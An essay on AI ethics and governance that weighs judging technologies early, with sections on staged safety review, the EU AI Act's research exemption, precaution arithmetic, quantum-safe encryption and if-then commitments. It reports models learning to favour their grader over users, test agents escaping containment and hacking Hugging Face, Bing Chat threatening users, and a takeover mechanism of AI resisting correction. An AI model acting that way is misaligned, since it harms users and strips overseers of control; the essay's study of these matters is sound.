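AI research can affect the public very quickly. Google researchers published BERT, a model for interpreting text, in October 2018, and a year later Google was using it on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its paper on R1, released the model's weights and put the model into its free chatbot, all on the same day. Within about a week, the chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. An ethicist who waited for the research to mature before studying its consequences would have started after millions of people had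 the product.

Foresight can also speed up, because experiments sometimes reveal a design's effects before release. One long-standing worry concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do whatever scores well instead of what serves its users. This is difficult to check because a good grader usually gives high scores to behaviour that serves users, so both kinds of model usually behave the same way.

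In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Because all the versions came from one run, the change is hard to explain by anything except the training.

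The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how far a finished product would favour its grader. It also doesn't show what harm users would suffer. OpenAI had also put o3 on sale more than a year earlier. But the method needs only saved versions of a partly trained model, which a company has months before release. Ethicists who could only have argued for this worry in 2015 can now ask for the measurement.

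AI systems can also cause harm at an early stage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in an incident METR investigated that August, were still under evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not bought or deployed the agents. On de Jong's scale, an unreleased system under test belongs around the middle, where consequences are still to be anticipated, but these agents had already harmed another company.

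The break-in counts against a rule that ties the study of consequences to a product's release, because the first test of a system that can act on other people's computers is already a kind of use. It does not refute Nordmann, who accepts forecasts of familiar kinds of harm, since hacking is a familiar harm.

### Staged review at OpenAI

AI developers have begun to build reviews around stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, staff use and release. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments, trains its most advanced ones without live internet access, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. When staff start to use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. On release, the company adds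 protection against misuse by the public.

De Jong would start with visions, whereas OpenAI starts with containment, a precaution against consequences during the research itself. The two approaches are compatible because OpenAI is managing danger and de Jong is dividing up ethical questions. But the reviews don't cover her first question, whether the technology is worth building.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a checkpoint during training, at which developers would have to document the safety of an advanced reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

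There is some evidence that people at OpenAI do pause or try to delay work on models. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. After an earlier two-week pause, the company said that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the chair of OpenAI's safety committee that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

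OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by employees also exposed failures that pre-release tests had missed in a long-running model. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited use. This is how a staged system should work, but the company learned that the tests before staff use were inadequate only because a later stage existed.

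The reviews are strongest where harm is sudden and technical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company estimates, before release, the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company's approach to harmful manipulation was still at an early stage. The table of design choices shows the same division, because it is much easier to test whether a model will help with an attack than whether it will gradually change a user's mind.

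A company reviewing its own products also has an incentive to move them toward release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began to address this in November 2026 by admitting outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Assessors inside the company can see a model at the research stage, when the public can't. Whether they could also stop a model is a separate and important question.

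### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a company sells a model or puts it into service. However, it does cover testing "in real world conditions" during that period.

This became an active dispute after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

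The plain text of the Act supports the lawyers' reading, since a laboratory evaluation of an unreleased model is testing before sale. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. An accident during a laboratory test fits that definition badly, which weakens the objection that the agents ended up in real-world conditions, whatever their developers intended.

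Two other replies look stronger. First, the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The legislators seem unlikely to have written "development" if they meant to exclude it entirely. Second, in guidelines from 2025, the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large initial training run as a single model. If a company tests a new version of a model it already sells, the Commission could therefore say that the model is on the market. The second reply depends on which models the companies were testing, and no court has ruled on either point.

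The exemption has a good purpose, since a student who tests a small model on a disconnected laptop shouldn't need a compliance department. But it rests on the assumption that a technology harms outsiders only after it reaches the market, and that has proved false for agents. Legislators could keep the exemption for the student and base the duty of care on what a system can reach during a test, whether or not anyone is selling it.

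### Effects that still take years

AI systems can reach people quickly, and some harms appear early. Wider social change is slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories took about four decades after the first central power stations to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their factories around the motors. Electric motors were already mature in 1890, but an observer who inspected one then would have learned almost nothing about these later changes.

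Researchers can look for early signs of some slow effects. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems, but did 17% worse than their classmates in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided this loss. The experiment revealed a likely harm and a way to reduce it within a few weeks, but it could not show what would happen to a country where all children had learned mathematics this way.

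Other effects appear only when people use AI at work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterward. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. But if using the AI did cause it, no test of the software would have detected the problem, because the software was working well and the change was in the doctors' own performance.

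The critics' argument still holds for effects like these, for products already on sale as much as for those in the laboratory. Rapid development makes the problem worse. If a harm takes ten years to appear and a company redesigns its product every two, the evidence will always be about a design that nobody uses any more. Researchers could still find out how ten years of using successive versions of chatbot memory affects people, but they would have to start following those people now.

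## Whether very large stakes justify judging early

People can wait ten years to learn how chatbot memory affects its users, because they will probably survive a mistake, but waiting is too dangerous when a technology might kill millions of people at once. De Jong therefore exempts possible catastrophes from her rule of thumb, provided that the technology looks feasible. She leaves the exact conditions for this exception to later research.

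The answer matters because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any technology to a catastrophe. If a frightening story is enough to justify judging early, almost every technology becomes an exception to the rule that we should wait.

### The threshold argument

Suppose a precaution loses us 1 unit of value but would certainly prevent a disaster that would lose us 10,000. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the precaution is worth taking when 10,000*p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 0.01%. So a person can have good reason to act even if they think the disaster is very unlikely.

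This arithmetic is correct, but with a new technology nobody can tell a probability of 0.02% from one of 0.0002%. The precaution saves twice what it costs if the probability is 0.02%, but wastes 98% of the money if it is 0.0002%. A government that took 1,000 such precautions against 1,000 imagined disasters, believing that each had a 0.02% chance when the true chance was 0.0002%, would spend 1,000 units to prevent an expected loss of 20.

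Whoever describes a possible disaster can also raise its stakes. If the loss is 10 billion, the probability threshold falls to one in ten billion, and nobody can be sure that a new technology's risk is below that. Any imaginable disaster therefore meets the threshold if it is large enough.

The calculation also assumes that the precaution does no harm. Suppose it lowers the chance of one disaster by *p* but raises the chance of another, equally bad one by *q*. The precaution is then worth taking only if *p* − *q* is above 0.01%. If *p* and *q* are equal, it is worthless however large the loss, because both are multiplied by the same loss.

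### Price and the icebergs

De Jong supports her exception by citing the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price's *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) starts from the safety engineering rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A ship's captain, for example, should ask whether there is a compelling reason to be confident that there are no icebergs ahead, rather than whether there is a compelling reason to think there are some.

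Price also worries that nobody will investigate, because of what he calls a reputation trap. A scientist who takes a disreputable idea seriously risks her own reputation, so respectable scientists avoid it, and their absence makes the idea look even worse. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature. Most physicists dismissed it after 1989, when many laboratories failed to reproduce the original experiment. Price thinks a cheap source of clean energy would be so valuable that cold fusion deserves serious attention even if it has only a 5% chance of being real.

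Price's example, cold fusion, doesn't support his argument much. He bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. He later conceded that one of them, Andrea Rossi, had not, and that there was evidence of dishonesty. A team funded by Google searched for cold fusion and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence, though it thought the search had been worthwhile. In 2022 Price still thought the claims of a Japanese cold fusion company were at least 80% likely to be true. One can accept his principle and still think he estimated the probabilities badly, which shows how hard they are to estimate.

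The principle is most convincing as a reason to look into a danger, since this usually takes far fewer resources than preventing it. If an investigation takes 0.1 units and would reliably show whether the 10,000-unit disaster is coming, it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.001%. But this threshold is one-tenth of the one for the precaution, so even more imagined disasters pass it. Price asks whether people could take unlikely ideas seriously without "opening the floodgates", and says he is not sure. A minimum probability of 5% would certainly prevent that, but it would also exclude most of the catastrophes that the threshold argument was meant to include.

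### Hansson's tests for a bare possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) offers a way to sort possibilities without estimating their probabilities. In what he calls a "mere possibility argument", someone reasons that nobody should develop a technology because it can lead to something terrible. Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and is about to fire it at his head for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even though nobody has reason to think it is.

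The difficulty is that people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. In practice people consider only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or choose those that suit the view they already hold. Hansson proposes two tests to correct for this:

- **Alternative effects:** could the technology also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important?
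- **Alternative causes:** is the same outcome just as plausible without the technology?

For example, an army might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people, or to gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The fear that nanotechnology will divide rich from poor fails the test of alternative causes, because any useful new technology might do that. The pistol example passes both tests, because putting the pistol down carries no comparable danger and the visitor is very unlikely to be shot if he doesn't pull the trigger.

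The test of alternative effects is a direct answer to the threshold argument because it checks for cases in which *p* and *q* are about equal. When two possibilities cancel out, this removes an argument against the technology but does not show that anyone should go ahead with it. Hansson adds that a possibility is more serious if it is novel, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system that is in balance.

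Science can often settle what the tests leave open. In her defence of speculative ethics, Roache mentioned the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the earth. Hansson replies in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that particles with the same or higher energies have always struck the planet from space. That answers the fear, but only because physicists took it seriously enough to check, as Price wants scientists to do.

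Hansson also shows that precautions can outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it. If a precaution does 1 unit of harm a year and stays in place for 30 years, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01% to 0.3%.

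### An AI catastrophe and a lonely user

The simplest argument about AI and extinction is that a very powerful AI could kill everyone, so nobody should build one. This argument fails the test of alternative effects. Such an AI could also save everyone, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic, and at this level of detail neither outcome is more plausible.

A better version describes a mechanism. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a system may acquire aims that its developers did not intend. If it is also far more capable than people and works without supervision, it may resist correction and take control of things that people need to survive. The o3 experiment and the Hugging Face break-in showed something like the early steps, but nobody has observed an AI taking that kind of control, and neither shows that an AI could overpower humanity.

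The hopeful story cancels this version only if it is equally plausible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong aims and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. On those figures, an AI that eliminated the pandemic risk would offset only a third of the risk it created.

People can also build the AI later. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, a five-year delay would add about 0.17 percentage points to the total risk. The delay would still reduce the total if developers used the time to cut the AI risk from 10% to below 9.83%. This calculation leaves out everyone who would die during those five years of diseases that AI might have cured. Ord's figures are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for the two possibilities to cancel out.

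The test of alternative causes gives different results depending on who is deciding. If one company stops, its rivals may build much the same system, so the catastrophe may be almost as likely as before. If all the leading developers stop together, it becomes considerably less likely. The same argument can therefore be a weak reason for one company to stop and a strong reason for an international agreement.

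So the detailed version of the argument deserves outcomes-oriented work now. But the tests do not produce a probability, just as Lazar's method does not produce one for transformative AI, so they cannot show that a particular expensive precaution is justified.

A worry about a smaller harm is a weaker reason to judge early. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users could make lonely people lonelier by replacing their friends, but it could also comfort them or give them the confidence to meet someone. Both effects are plausible and about equally important, so the mere possibility of harm is no reason to leave the memory out.

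Evidence could break this tie. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, and found that those who used it more ended up lonelier. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. A company can reasonably find out by testing the memory on a few thousand people, because it can still change the product afterwards.

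### The quantum threat to encryption

De Jong's own example of a possible exception is the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor very large numbers. Much of today's encryption is safe only because ordinary computers can't do this.

After Shor's result, the danger depended on engineering progress that people could measure. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, which was still far more than any machine had.

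The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a rule for when to start preparing for quantum computers that can break current encryption. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a large quantum computer exists. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, it is already too late to protect everything, because eavesdroppers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. A hospital that must keep records secret for 25 years and needs 10 years to change its systems is too late to protect all of them, even if such a computer is 30 years away.

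Governments began with small steps. In 2015 the US National Security Agency announced that it planned to move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose new methods and attack one another's proposals. The attacks proved useful in 2022, when two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in 2024.

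The main expense is replacing the old encryption, which the White House estimated in 2024 would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035. If a successful attack on those agencies would cost $100 billion (an invented figure), replacement pays for itself when the probability of such an attack is above about 7%. In a 2024 survey by Mosca and Marco Piani, experts' estimates for the next ten years averaged between 19% and 34%, depending on how their answers are read. The case for replacement therefore didn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

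The precaution also does fairly well on Hansson's tests. The new methods might be weaker than the old ones, as that broken candidate was, but engineers can use both together, so that an attacker has to break both. Encryption might also fail without a quantum computer, if someone discovers better mathematics, which is another reason to make it easy to replace.

This second danger has become more pressing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in the week of 30 November that weakens the mathematical basis of two of the new standards. The company said its method does not break them in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the NSA said AI developers had privately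 disclosed discoveries affecting the cryptography now in use. US agencies said jointly that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

In the latest official statement, on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with their most critical systems. Otto notes that an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. In its advice, the NSA gives as much weight to being able to replace an encryption method as to the method's strength.

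Governments therefore had a proven mechanism, a measurable obstacle and a specific remedy, and they increased their spending as the evidence improved. The argument about AI and extinction is much stronger than a bare possibility, because there is some evidence for its mechanism. It is weaker than the quantum case because it has nothing like Shor's proof and no agreed remedy that anyone could install.

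If de Jong's exception requires this sort of evidence, it isn't so broad that it leaves her rule with no force. But then large stakes only reduce the amount of evidence needed for early assessment, and don't justify it by themselves.

### Demands for evidence

Governments face the same problem when they regulate AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls it the "evidence dilemma". According to its second edition, from February 2026, AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

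In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said the rules had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that year that "highly committal" rules should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A regulator who waits for such evidence may be waiting for something that only the company has and would rather not share.

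Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Not knowing the consequences can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt rules that produce information sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for process rules, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

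This is a good answer to much of the dilemma, because process rules usually cost less, so a smaller probability of harm justifies them. Some of the 15 would still be expensive, particularly the outside assessments. Casper and colleagues note that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these, but that would not help a smaller company that has made no such promise.

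Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence", and point out that recent statements about AI sound similar. But the US Surgeon General had already reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry was denying existing evidence, whereas there is little evidence so far for some AI risks.

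People who want evidence first can reply that bad rules are hard to remove, and the lifelong bans on blood donation support this. But the argument only counts against rules that commit us to a course, and many people who want evidence first accept rules that don't. Bommasani and colleagues returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025 and wrote that policy should also help to generate evidence.

California's next law took much the same approach. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not restrict which models they may build.

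### If-then commitments

A developer can also decide now what it will do if a danger appears. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea in 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under a typical commitment, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will not release it without strong safeguards and protection against theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

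In principle, this avoids what Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional. The developer takes the costly step only if the dangerous capability arrives, and doesn't claim that it will. People who disagree about how likely the capability is can therefore agree on the commitment.

Some forecasting is still necessary, though. Somebody has to decide which capabilities to test for, so a danger nobody has thought of triggers no response. Preparation also takes time. If a company needs a year to secure a model against government hackers and starts only when a test comes back positive, it must either stop for a year or run the model unprotected. To avoid both, it has to start before a test comes back positive, so it needs some idea of how soon the capability will arrive.

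The tests have also been less decisive than the wording suggests. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies in effect adopted Price's burden of proof, since they asked whether they could be confident that there was no danger. This was sensible, and they could afford it because they could still sell the models.

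Promises to stop have lasted less well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change.

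The companies' reason is what we would expect from the test of alternative causes. A developer that stops alone takes the whole loss, while the danger may remain almost the same. The commitments still have some use, since they have produced tests and safeguards that might not otherwise exist. But they bind a company only weakly if it can change what it promised to do just as the condition for doing it is met.

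SB 53 addresses part of this weakness. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish. They can still make material changes, but must publish them with a justification within 30 days. A law that set the same conditions for every leading developer and had outsiders run the tests would remove the excuse that a rival might go ahead, at least among the companies it covered.
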